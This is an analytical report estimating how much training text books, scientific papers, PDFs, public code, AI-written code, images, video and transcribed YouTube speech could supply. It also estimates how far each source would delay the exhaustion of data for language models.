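| Repetition is worthless | 1 | 100 trillion | 1.3 years earlier | 2.1 years earlier |
| Published forecast | 3 | 300 trillion | none | none |
| Four epochs | 3.7 | 370 trillion | 0.2 years later | 0.4 years later |
| Four epochs and strong weight decay | 7.8 | 780 trillion | 1.1 years later | 1.8 years later |
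| Four epochs and ensembles | 14 | 1,400 trillion | 1.8 years later | 2.9 years later |

A factor of 3 to 4 is well supported and moves the date by less than six months. Sixteen epochs would be worth a factor of 10.6 under the original formula and delay the date by 1.4 years at 2.4-fold growth, but the formula is least reliable for heavy repetition. The factors of 8 and 14 depend on compute that nobody has yet. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's level in July 2025, they would reach the threshold for strong weight decay in about 2030 and the compute needed for the full ensemble in about 2033.

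## Books, scientific papers and other long documents

A typical book has more than 100,000 tokens, compared with about 700 for the average English web page in FineWeb. Much of what people have printed was never a web page, so books, papers and official records are obvious sources of more text.

### How much text books contain

Google once planned to scan every book in the world, so it had to find out how many there were. Taycher (2010), in *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!*, describes the count. Google collected nearly a billion catalogue records from more than 150 suppliers and merged those that described the same volume, which left about 210 million. Excluding maps, recordings and everything else that was not printed and bound reduced this to 146 million. About 16 million of those were bound journals and government documents, and the remaining 129,864,880 were books. At 100,000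 words per book and 0.8 words per token,

130 million × 100,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 16 trillion tokens

The length of a book is the weakest part of this estimate, because it varies widely between collections. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) published the text of 983,004 old volumes that Google had scanned at Harvard Library, averaging 246,000 tokens each, in *Institutional Books 1.0*. Villalobos and colleagues sampled 301 books from Books3, a collection of copyrighted books, and their figures imply about 142,000 tokens each. The 492,281 copyrighted books that the National Library of Norway supplied for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) averaged only 37,000 words. That library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian, including short ones, whereas a research library holds more long works.

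| Average length taken from | Tokens per book | Total for 130 million books |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian books | 46,000 | 6 trillion |
| Assumption of 100,000 words | 125,000 | 16 trillion |
| Books3 | 142,000 | 18 trillion |
| Harvard Library | 246,000 | 32 trillion |

Google's count includes many duplicates. It treats the hardcover and paperback of one text as two books, and every edition of *Hamlet* as a separate book. At Harvard, about 4% of the volumes were near-copies of others. The worldwide share is probably higher, because a single library has little reason to buy the same text twice. But the count also leaves out everything published since 2010.

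English accounts for 44% of the tokens in the Harvard collection, German for 17% and French for 14%. About 91% of the volumes are out of copyright. That share isn't representative of books in general, because most of the volumes with a known date were published between 1820 and 1920, and newer books are usually still in copyright.

### Losses from scanning and duplicates

The Harvard dataset contains less than 1% as many volumes as Google counted. Its text is imperfect because optical character recognition (OCR) software extracted it from photographs of the pages. Google scores the OCR quality of each volume, and the Harvard average is 88, apparently out of 100. Tables come out worst because the software often puts every cell on its own line.

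Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, cleaned the collection further and reduced it from 242 billion tokens to 217 billion. Little of the reduction came from removing real text. They deleted 2 million pages that Google had scanned twice, 273 million running headers and footers, and 434 million page numbers. They also rejoined words split at the ends of lines, which lowered the token count.

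They then searched for near-identical paragraphs across all the volumes. Extra copies made up about 5% of the paragraphs overall and 8% of the English ones. The most common was a notice about library fines, with more than 21,000 copies, followed by table fragments such as "Do. Do. Do.", an old abbreviation of "ditto". Except for the fines notice, they marked the copies but kept them in the dataset, because deleting paragraphs would leave gaps in the books.

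Developers with stricter standards lose much more text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on English text from before 1913. Its developers kept a Harvard book only if it scored above 92 on two measures of OCR quality. The books they kept supplied 97.7% of the model's 54 billion training tokens, according to Lowry-Duda and colleagues. Those books contain about half of the English text in the Harvard collection, though the cut-off date removed some of the rest.

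### Papers, court records and government documents

Scientific papers are numerous but short. In a sample that Villalobos and colleagues took from arXiv, a free online archive of papers, the average was 47,000 characters, or about 15,500 tokens. At that length, 100 million papers would contain

100 million × 15,500 ≈ 1.6 trillion tokens

The number of papers is an assumption, but even twice as many papers would contain only a fifth as much text as the estimate for books. The average length is probably too high, since arXiv papers contain many formulas, which take many tokens. A crawler can collect only open-access papers. If half of all papers were behind a paywall, 0.8 trillion tokens would be freely available.

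Court documents add less. The same sampling gives about 4,500 tokens per document, so even 100 million of them would contain less than half a trillion tokens. Google's 16 million bound journals and government documents would contain about 3.9 trillion tokens if they are as long as the Harvard volumes, although the journals overlap with the estimate for papers.

### Text from PDFs

Many reports, papers and legal documents are online as PDF files, which most builders of web datasets have ignored. A PDF records where to draw each character on the page, so a program has to work out the order of the words, and a scanned PDF contains only pictures of the pages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, extracted more than 3 trillion tokens from the PDFs in Common Crawl (*FinePDFs*, 2025).

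PDFs make up only about 0.6% of Common Crawl's files, and many are incomplete. Until April 2025 the crawler cut off files at 1 megabyte, which truncated a quarter of the PDFs in one 2023 crawl. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million of the affected files again and recovered 137 million usable ones. The success rate was much lower for older crawls because many links were dead.

After removing identical and damaged files, the team had 1.29 billion PDFs. It used a method that takes little compute on the 919 million that already contained text, and an OCR model on the other 369 million. Extraction failed for about 14% of the PDFs that went through OCR, compared with 1% of the rest. The OCR model also produced fluent, made-up paragraphs for some pages that were blank or had only pictures. This affected about 0.1% of pages, and the team removed the ones it found.

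Duplicates caused the largest losses. Deleting exact copies reduced the 583 million English documents to 364 million, filtering out spam left 313 million, and removing near-copies left 207 million. The finished dataset still includes hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records, which differ just enough to count as separate documents.

InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025) reports that the dataset contains 475 million documents in 1,733 languages. They average about 6,300 tokens each, for a total of about 3 trillion. The indexed web has about four times as much text as Common Crawl. If it also has four times as many usable PDFs, they would contain about 12 trillion tokens.

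Other open collections are smaller. *AI chatbots need more books to learn from* (infoDOCKET, 2025) lists the Common Pile as 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. At 4 bytes per token, that would be about 2 trillion tokens, and only part of it is books and papers. Hugging Face also describes Common Corpus, a similar collection from the French company PleIAs, as smaller than FinePDFs.

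| Dataset | Material | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FinePDFs | PDFs from Common Crawl | over 3 trillion |
| Common Pile v0.1 | Public domain and openly licensed text of many kinds | about 2 trillion |
| Training text of talkie-1930 | English text from before 1931 | 260 billion |
| Institutional Books 1.0 | Harvard volumes | 242 billion |
| Institutional Books, Enriched Text | The same volumes, cleaned | 217 billion |

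These totals overlap. For example, the developers of talkie-1930, another model trained only on old text, also used the Harvard books.

### Why developers want long documents

A model can learn to use information from 50,000 tokens earlier only if its training data includes passages that long whose endings depend on their beginnings. Joining unrelated web pages doesn't help, because nothing on the first page makes the last one easier to predict. More than 629,000 of the Harvard volumes exceed 100,000 tokens. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) used these books, along with scientific PDFs, to measure how a model's predictions change as it sees more of the preceding text, up to about 130,000 tokens. The developers of K2-V2, an open reasoning model, used the Harvard books as long documents later in training.

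Most documents in FinePDFs are short. The median is about 5,300 characters, twice that of comparable web datasets. But the longest 5% have at least 68,000 characters each, compared with 11,000 to 13,000 in the other datasets.

Books are also attractive as training data because a publisher has selected them and someone has usually corrected them. Cohen (2026), in *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest*, calls library collections humanity's most "editorially refined record" and proposes that libraries make their scanned books available to academic and non-profit developers. Books and papers also cover specialist subjects at greater length than most web pages. Copyright status matters here because books old enough to be out of copyright may be outdated. A medical textbook from 1890 has been edited as carefully as a modern one, but much of its content has been superseded.

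### Whether books and papers make models better

For years developers assumed that books, papers and encyclopaedias improved their models, and mixed them with web pages. In 2023 models trained on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text alone, performed well, which cast doubt on this assumption. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment from the same year with the Pile, a dataset of web text and curated sources, in which raising the share of web text to between 40 and 70% substantially improved the models. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues later filtered 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and got better models than with other open datasets.

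These results show that a developer can do without books, but they don't show that books are useless. Even in the Pile experiment, 30 to 60% of the best mixture came from other sources. *Meta-rater* (2025), a study of methods for selecting training text, reports that models trained only on Common Crawl did worse in all three groups of tests than models trained on mixed sources, with the largest drop in commonsense reasoning.

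To find out whether adding PDFs to web text helps, Hugging Face trained models with 1.67 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens each and compared their scores on a range of tests. Models trained only on PDFs scored about as well as those trained on a strong mixture of filtered web text. Models trained on both scored higher than either, and higher than those trained on Nemotron-CC v2, the best web dataset in the comparison. The best result came from mixing web text with the PDFs that a scoring program had rated most educational.

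The tests probably don't measure all the value of PDFs. When the team selected documents for advanced educational content, the models hardly improved, possibly because none of the tests required expert knowledge. The experiment also didn't face a shortage of PDFs, but a developer who wanted PDFs to make up a quarter of a 30-trillion-token dataset would need 7.5 trillion tokens of them, or two and a half passes over FinePDFs.

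The best experiment on books comes from Norway, where the government wanted to know what copyrighted works contribute to language models before deciding how to pay their authors. De la Rosa and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 40 billion words that included no copyrighted books and few copyrighted newspapers, and another on 82 billion words that included both. Each model processed about 256 billion tokens, or roughly three epochs of the smaller dataset and two of the larger. Adding the books and newspapers tended to improve results across 28 tasks.

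Repetition is unlikely to explain the difference, since training on the same text for three epochs works almost as well as training on fresh text. But books and newspapers account for only 26 billion of the 42 billion words added to the larger dataset. Much of the rest was extra text in other languages, which the team added to keep the proportions constant.

To separate the effects, the team continued training the first model on nine selections of books and newspapers. Fiction seemed to make it worse. The tasks included translation, summaries and factual questions, but none required a model to write or follow a long story, so the result may reflect the choice of tests more than the value of novels as training data.

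*Stacked from One* (2026) reports that leaving Books3 out of a later stage of training made models worse at predicting text. This is weaker evidence that books help in general, because one of the three test collections consisted of old books, which a model trained on books should predict better, and another consisted of scientific papers.

### How long this text would delay exhaustion

Books, papers, bound journals, government documents and PDFs add up to about 34 trillion tokens, or 50 trillion if books are as long on average as Harvard's. Some of this is counted twice, since many PDFs are papers or government documents. The table applies the delay formula to the indexed web's 100 trillion usable unique tokens and assumes that developers could use all of the added text and repeat it as often as web text.

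| Added text | Tokens | Delay at 2.4-fold growth | Delay at 1.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinePDFs and the Harvard books | 3.2 trillion | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| All books | 16 trillion | 2 months | 3 months |
| All the sources above | 34 trillion | 4 months | 7 months |
| The same, with books of Harvard's length | 50 trillion | 6 months | 9 months |

The reserve is larger relative to the text in Common Crawl. All the world's books would have about as many tokens as FineWeb, which is filtered from Common Crawl, so they would double the text available to a developer who had used all of FineWeb. But most books are under copyright, many exist only on paper, and the largest developers have already used some of them, as dozens of lawsuits from authors and publishers allege. The remaining books would therefore delay the exhaustion date for those developers by less than the table suggests.

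## Public source code

Unlike most books, much source code is free for anyone to download. Programmers keep it in repositories, which are folders that record every change to a project. The website GitHub is the largest host of public repositories.

### How much code is public

GitHub had 395 million public repositories in 2025, 63% of its total, according to FAUN.dev. Software Heritage (2026), a non-profit archive of public code, reported in January 2026 that it held more than 27 billion unique files from 421 million projects. By March it had 28 billion, and *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) gives a count of 30.2 billion.

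A file may be a long program, a photograph or a list of settings, so these counts are a poor guide to the amount of text. The best measure comes from The Stack, a series of open datasets for training models on code. For the latest version, *The Stack v3* (2026), Hugging Face downloaded 224 million GitHub repositories by August 2025, skipping most forks, which are users' own copies of other people's repositories.

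The repositories contained 43.9 billion files, but 28.3 billion were unusable as code. Nearly half of the unusable files were images and other binary files, files over 5 megabytes, or links. The rest were text, such as data files, that the team's software did not recognise as any language. The remaining files came to 113.7 terabytes, counting identical files once. At about 3.2 bytes per token for code in this dataset, that is roughly 35 trillion tokens.

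### From terabytes to training tokens

Most of this text is never used to train a model. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the steps for the previous version in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*. They started from Software Heritage's September 2023 archive and took only the latest state of each GitHub repository's main branch, which gave 67.5 terabytes.

Filtering by licence removed less code than one might expect. The team kept files with no licence and files with a permissive licence, which allows almost any reuse. It excluded commercially licensed files and those under copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms, but there was relatively little copyleft code. Requiring explicit permission removes much more. *Common Corpus* (2025) kept only permissively licensed code from the first two versions of The Stack, and 283 billion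 tokens remained after quality filtering.

Next the team grouped files that overlapped by about 70% or more and kept one from each group, which cut the data to 32.1 terabytes. It then deleted files with extremely long lines, few letters or large blocks of encoded data, and files marked in their first lines as generated by a program. Volunteers looked through about 1,000 file types and rejected 130.

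Finally, the team capped the most common formats, cutting Java and JavaScript to 200 gigabytes each and HTML pages to 100. This left about 2 terabytes, or 3% of the starting amount, containing 775 billion tokens. Malware and programmers' requests to remove their code accounted for fewer than 100,000 of the hundreds of millions of files.

| | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
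| Newest code | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Full dataset | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Without near-copies | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | 2.0 TB, 775 billion tokens | 15.9 TB, 4.9 trillion tokens |

(Hugging Face lists about 550 billion tokens for v2, which is closer to the 525 billion in a smaller variant with 17 programming languages.)

The training set grew eightfold in bytes between v2 and v3, while the full dataset grew only 1.7-fold. Most of the increase must therefore come from changes in processing rather than from two more years of new code. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that one of these changes fixed a bug that had made the v2 pipeline discard more files than intended. The estimate of usable code, like the estimate for web text, has risen mainly because developers changed which data they keep.

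Other recent datasets are far smaller. *UltraData-Code* (2026) applied stricter filters to 11 languages from v3, and its figures imply about 245 billion tokens in total, a twentieth of the v3 training set.

### Why code shrinks more than prose

Programmers usually copy far more than prose writers do. A project that depends on a library often includes the library's full source code, and every fork starts as a copy of an entire repository. Tools also create the same configuration files in many projects. The crawl for the first version of The Stack found 51.76 billion files, of which 5.28 billion were unique, according to ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack*. About 90% of the files were exact copies, compared with two thirds of the filtered web documents for Olmo 3. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that deduplication and other preprocessing cut its raw GitHub data by about 98%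 before any quality filtering.

In v2, HTML and JavaScript made up 55% of the bytes in 32 popular languages after deduplication, but only 16% after filtering and size limits. The 600 or so less common languages together added about 250 billion tokens to the training set.

### Commit histories, issues and notebooks

The Stack contains one snapshot of each repository, but a repository also stores every earlier version of its files. Chopra measured 306 active repositories and found that a typical repository's history contains the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. In 25 mature projects, the figure was 89.

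Hardly any of this is new text, because about nine in ten tokens of a changed file were already there before the change. Deleting exact copies doesn't help, since no two versions are identical, but grouping near-copies and keeping one from each group reduces the history to about twice the size of the current code. Histories could therefore at most double the code from such repositories. The gain for GitHub as a whole is probably smaller, because Chopra's sample left out repositories with fewer than 200 commits.

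Some developers train models on commits, the recorded changes to code, from which the models learn how programmers edit code. Chopra notes that Seed-Coder's developers used about 100 billion tokens of commit data.

Programmers also write a lot of prose around their code. They report bugs as "issues", and they propose changes in pull requests, which other people review and discuss. They also write notebooks, which mix code with explanations and results. Lozhkov and colleagues collected all three:

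| Source | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | 20 billion |
| Issues | 11 billion |
| Jupyter notebooks, in two formats | 31 billion |
| Kaggle notebooks | 1.7 billion |
| Documentation | 1.6 billion |

Together they come to about 65 billion tokens, 8% of the amount of code in v2. The team filtered strictly, using 3.3 million of about 300 million pull requests. Even a much looser selection would be small compared with the 4.9 trillion tokens of code in v3.

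### How much code models use

Lozhkov and colleagues trained their largest model, StarCoder2-15B, on 4.1 trillion tokens. Their dataset had only 913 billion unique tokens, so they repeated it about four and a half times. *daVinci-LLM* reports collecting 187 billion tokens of code from GitHub and adding 220 billion from an Nvidia dataset and 20 billion of synthetic code.

Larger developers use several times as much. Meta reported that code made up 17% of the training data for Llama 3, or about 2.6 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported training Qwen3-Coder, released in July 2025, on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code. That is about 5.3 trillion tokens of code, slightly more than the whole training set of The Stack v3. The total may count some data more than once, and Alibaba used an older model to clean up and rewrite some of the data. Still, developers of coding models seem much closer to running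 out of good public code than developers of general models are to running out of web text.

### Code as a substitute for prose

A developer who runs short of prose could train on more code instead, if code also teaches a model skills that are useful outside programming. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in the same paper as their formula for repeated text. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each, replacing a growing share of the web text with Python code. The average score on 19 language tasks did not fall until code made up more than half of the data. On two of the tasks, turning structured data into sentences and keeping track of objects in a short story, even a little code raised the scores. They concluded that code could double the data available to a developer interested only in natural language.

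Later experiments mostly agree that code helps with reasoning, but they differ on factual knowledge. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues found that adding code to pretraining improved scores by up to 8.2% on natural-language reasoning and 4.2% on world knowledge, relative to training on text alone. The same year, Jackson Petty and colleagues found that a higher share of code improved arithmetic and tasks with structured output, but harmed some tasks that depend on grammar or real-world knowledge. The harm is easy to explain when the total number of tokens is fixed, because adding code then means removing prose. A developer who had already used all the available prose could add code without removing any.

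The main obstacle is that there is too little code. To double its data with code, a developer needs as much code as prose, but the 4.9 trillion tokens in v3 are only about 5% of the 100 trillion usable unique tokens on the indexed web. Adding them would delay the exhaustion date by about three weeks if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, or five weeks if they grow 1.7-fold. Even if developers could use all 99.3 terabytes of deduplicated code, or about 31 trillion tokens, the delay would be four months at the faster rate and six at the slower one. These estimates assume that the figure for the web includes none of this code, although many web pages contain some.

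### Code written by AI

Public code is now growing quickly, but people are writing a shrinking share of it. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* (2026) reports that GitHub users made 7.4 billion commits a month by late 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, wrote the first draft of over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. It puts the number of agent-drafted pull requests in September at 110 million, about six times the number in March. Other pull requests also increased, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million, so agents were not simply replacing human work.

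A share of pull requests is not a share of code, since one request may change a single line and another ten thousand. Researchers have tried several ways to get closer to the amount of AI-written code:

- **Functions.** *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 29 to 30% of the Python functions from US contributors on GitHub by the end of 2024.
- **Traces.** *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests to the repositories of AI developers by mid-2026. This is a minimum, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace.
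- **Attributed commits.** *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) collected over 300,000 commits credited to five coding assistants, and their number rose sharply from mid-2025.

Programs that try to recognise AI-written code from its style seem to be unreliable. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran such detectors on eight repositories. In one, they flagged 82% of the code from 2021 and 70% of the code from 2025. Since few programmers had AI assistants in 2021, much of the flagged code from that year must have been written by people.

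AI-written code probably still makes up a modest share of The Stack v3. The full dataset grew from 67.5 to 113.7 terabytes after 2023, so about 41% of it may be new. If AI wrote 30% of the new part, it wrote about 12% of the whole, leaving about 4.3 trillion human-written tokens in the training set. This estimate is rough because the two versions came from different crawls and the 30% is itself an estimate for Python in one country.

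A crawl made at the end of 2026 would contain a much larger share of AI-generated code. Developers can still recover most of the older human code, since repositories record when each change was made and Software Heritage keeps old copies. But to count new public code as an addition to the human stock, they now need to know who wrote it.

### Code that a computer can test

A shortage of human code matters less than a shortage of human prose, because a computer can check whether a program works, while no comparable test exists for a biography or a legal argument. A developer can have a model write many solutions to a problem, run them against tests and train only on those that pass. Lozhkov and colleagues used an early dataset of this kind, with over 200,000 examples. To make it, a program had translated Python functions into less common languages such as Lua and OCaml and checked the results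 with tests. The team also used compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a computer, to produce another 6 billion tokens of training text from about 4 million programs.

Old repositories can still supply training tasks after a model has read all their code. If a programmer fixed a bug, a developer can restore the project to its state before the fix, give the model the bug report and use the project's tests to judge the model's repair. The 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, come from only 12 repositories. Chopra notes that training sets for coding agents now include repositories as they stood at thousands of past commits. The model can attempt each task many times, so the amount of training text depends more on compute than on how much code people have written.

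Much of this still depends on people, who wrote the original projects and reported the bugs. Tests catch only the mistakes that the people who wrote them thought of, and a program can pass them all and still be insecure or impossible to maintain. For security and maintainability, developers still need examples and judgements from experienced programmers.

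## Images, video and audio

Developers also train models on images, video and audio, which people produce in enormous quantities. How much this data could add to the supply of text depends on how many tokens each image or recording counts as, and on how much a model learns about language from each token.

### Tokens in a picture

Before a model can train on a picture, a program called an encoder usually divides it into small squares and turns each square into a token. The developer chooses how many tokens to use per image. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, uses 256 for a small image, while *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,024.

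Neighbouring squares of an image often look alike, so many of these tokens add little information. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that an image contains at least as much information as 3 tokens of text. They take the geometric mean of 3 and a few hundred, which gives about 30 tokens per image.

The next table shows how much this choice matters. It applies four values to 10 trillion photographs and to the 9.5 trillion seconds of video that people upload to YouTube in ten years, counting each second as one image.

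| Tokens per image | Photographs | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 trillion | 28 trillion |
| 30 | 300 trillion | 284 trillion |
| 256 | 2,600 trillion | 2,400 trillion |
| 1,024 | 10,000 trillion | 9,700 trillion |

Uncertainty about this conversion is probably one reason the highest figure in Epoch AI's later estimate for text, images and video combined is 50 times the lowest.

### The published totals

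Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of images at 300 trillion tokens. They say people take a couple of trillion photographs a year, but their total matches one trillion a year for ten years. Two trillion a year over the same period would give 600 trillion tokens. Both figures count every photograph taken, including those never put online.

For video, they started from the 500 hours that people upload to YouTube every minute. Over a year, that comes to

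500 × 3,600 × 525,600 ≈ 0.95 trillion seconds

and ten years at 30 tokens a second give about 284 trillion tokens. The paper prints 100 trillion. It then assumes that YouTube's share of the world's video equals its 7% share of internet traffic, and arrives at 1,350 trillion tokens for all video. With 284 trillion, the same step gives about 4,050 trillion, three times as much. The printed total fits 10 tokens a second, not the stated 30.

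The 7% figure is a larger problem than the arithmetic, because using it multiplies YouTube's total by 14. Villalobos and colleagues themselves doubt that other platforms have more varied and useful video than YouTube. If they are right, the useful total is at most twice YouTube's, or less than 570 trillion tokens.

Video is easy to produce, though most footage from constant recording would show very little happening. Manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020. The group estimates that if all of them recorded for a year, they would capture about a thousand times as much video as now exists on the web.

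### How large YouTube is

Researchers have since measured the number of public YouTube videos directly. YouTube assigns each video a random 11-character code, so they can estimate the total from the share of possible codes that lead to a public video. There are 18.4 quintillion possible codes, and only about one guess in 1.4 billion would succeed, so *Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a faster way to sample them. The researchers' summary, the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), gives 10 to 14 billion public videos, depending on the method.

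*TubeCensus* (2026) lists 106 million YouTube channels, which had an average of 46.3 videos each in October 2025, or about 4.9 billion videos. The study estimates that these make up 30 to 36% of all YouTube videos, which implies a total of about 15 billion. The percentage relies on earlier estimates by McGrady's group, so the total isn't independent confirmation of their work.

The website societas.online gives the median length of the sampled videos as 615 seconds. This must be the mean, since 82% of the videos lasted ten minutes or less. For 14 billion videos, it gives

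14 billion × 615 ≈ 8.6 trillion seconds

which is within 10% of the figure from the upload rate. At least a fifth of this running time belongs to the 3.9% of videos that last an hour or more.

### Speech as text

Much of what a language model could learn from a video is in the spoken words, and these need no doubtful conversion, because a program can transcribe them. People speak 100 to 160 words a minute, or about 2 to 3.3 tokens a second in English. Many other languages take more tokens per word, so 3 to 4 tokens a second is a reasonable estimate for YouTube as a whole. The amount of text is then

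tokens = seconds of video × share with speech × tokens per second

The share with speech is the weakest input. When McGrady and colleagues looked through a subsample by hand, nearly 30% of the videos were about video games, some of them without any narration. If people talk during half of the running time, YouTube contains

8.6 trillion × 0.5 × 3.5 ≈ 15 trillion tokens

of speech, about as much text as all the world's books. Assuming speech for a quarter of the time at the lower rate gives 6 trillion tokens, and constant speech at the higher rate gives 34 trillion. About 32% of the videos with a detectable language are in English, so the English part is probably around 5 trillion. Much of this is casual talk. The sample included recorded video calls and homework assignments, and a transcript of these is probably worth less than the same number of tokens from a book.

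OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube to train GPT-4, according to a New York Times report summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had just said that such transcription would be a "clear violation" of the site's rules. Google reportedly did the same (Fortune, 2024). A million hours of continuous speech is only 11 to 14 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 13 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues assume for GPT-4. It is also less than 0.05% of YouTube's total running time, so nearly all of the site's speech was left.

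### Open collections

The collections that researchers can use are much smaller. For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) used 2 billion captioned images from the DFN dataset, 600 million from COYO, and 141 million web documents that mix text and pictures. At 30 tokens per image, the 2.6 billion captioned images come to 78 billion tokens. The estimate for all photographs is almost 4,000 times larger.

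Many open image collections also shrink with age because they contain only web addresses and captions, and users have to download the pictures themselves. If 2 to 16% of links break each year, as most studies of web pages find, a five-year-old collection has lost 10 to 58% of its pictures.

Open audio collections are usually much smaller than image collections, according to Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*. They trained on up to 25 billion audio tokens. Their encoder produces 40 tokens per second of sound, so this is at most 174,000 hours of audio, and a transcript of it would have only about 2 billion text tokens.

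### When media help each other and when they compete

Adding pictures or sound to a model's training can help it with text if both teach it something in common. It can also do harm, because the model has to use the same parameters for both. Aghajanyan and colleagues described this balance with a formula based on more than 250 training runs. For a model trained on equal amounts of two media, the average loss is

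L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/N^a + B/D^b

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models, each trained on one medium. C is the maximum benefit the two media can give each other, and the last two terms are the harm from competition, which shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. Joint training gives a lower loss than separate training once C is larger than the sum of these two terms. For speech and text, the formula predicted that competition would disappear at 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The group trained a model of that size, and it did better than separate speech and text models.

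This doesn't show that speech can replace text. The formula averages the loss over both media, so the gain may have come partly or wholly from better predictions of sound. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies another weakness in this kind of research. Several groups added plain text to collections of captioned images, which changed both the proportion of captioned images and the total amount of data, so their results can't separate the two effects.

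Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on text and images together and found that loss falls with model size and data at nearly the same rates as in text-only models. But they kept the mixture fixed within each series of runs, so more images always came with more text.

### What happens to text loss

A better test keeps the amount of text fixed and adds images or video. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without captions slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary web text but slightly worsened its predictions of a collection of notes. Adding captioned images gave the worst predictions of any mixture. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused this, rather than the images, because captions are written differently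 from other web text. Synthetic captions differ even more from web text, and they did more harm.

Their other comparisons also show small effects in both directions. At 10^21 FLOP, a dense model trained on text and images had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model. Among mixture-of-experts models, the text-only one did better, with a perplexity of 12.0 compared with 12.3 for the one trained on both.

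*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports a similar test with 50 billion tokens of text and up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images. The more images the researchers added, the slightly worse the model became at language. In a further experiment, they trained models on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of various kinds of pictures, and compared their perplexity on text with that of a text-only model:

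| Pictures added | Change in perplexity on text |
|---|---|
| Plain coloured backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Photographs | +0.075 |

Blank images, such as a plain blue rectangle, helped the model most. They contain no facts about the world, so the improvement must have some other cause, perhaps an effect on how training proceeds. Real photographs and video, which do contain such facts, made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

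Khandelwal and colleagues found a similar pattern in 268 training runs of mixture-of-experts models. Text and images interfered with each other, while audio had almost no effect on text. When they trained a finished text model further, its text loss rose sharply if only a fifth of the new data was text, but not if four fifths was.

Transfer from text to images is much clearer. Both Meta studies found that adding text to a fixed amount of visual data made models better at generating images, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that it also made them better at understanding images. A developer short of images could therefore use more text, but the reverse helps little.

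One exception is reasoning about space. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of combined image and text data. The combined data hardly changed average scores on 16 text benchmarks, but the larger models trained on it did better on text-only questions about mazes and maps.

### The value of a picture token

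The results of Wu and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of how much text this data can replace. When they added one token of it for every ten tokens of text, the model needed only 0.952 times as much compute on text to reach the text loss of a text-only model. In their experiments, the best number of text tokens grew as compute to the power of 0.35. Since 0.952^0.35 is about 0.983, the model needed 1.7% less text. It read 0.098 tokens of combined data for each token of text in the original run, so each of these was worth

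0.017 ÷ 0.098 ≈ 0.17 text tokens

With two added tokens for every ten of text, the value falls to 0.16, and with three it falls to 0.13. These figures are probably too high for pictures alone, because the added data included captions and longer passages of ordinary text. Reaching the same text loss with less text also took 5 to 17% more compute in total than training on text alone.

A value this small is hard to confirm or rule out. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that the 520 billion tokens of added data in the experiment by Tong and colleagues would have lowered the loss by only 0.004 if they had been worth a tenth as much as text. The effect of unfamiliar captions could easily hide a reduction that small.

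### Two delays

The next table uses a transfer value of 0.15 text tokens per image token. A 30-token image is therefore worth 4.5 text tokens, not far above the minimum of 3 that Villalobos and colleagues cite. The delay formula and its assumptions are the same as for books.

| Added data | Worth in text tokens | Delay at 2.4-fold growth | Delay at 1.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed speech from YouTube | 15 trillion | 2 months | 3 months |
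| Pictures from YouTube's videos | 43 trillion | 5 months | 8 months |
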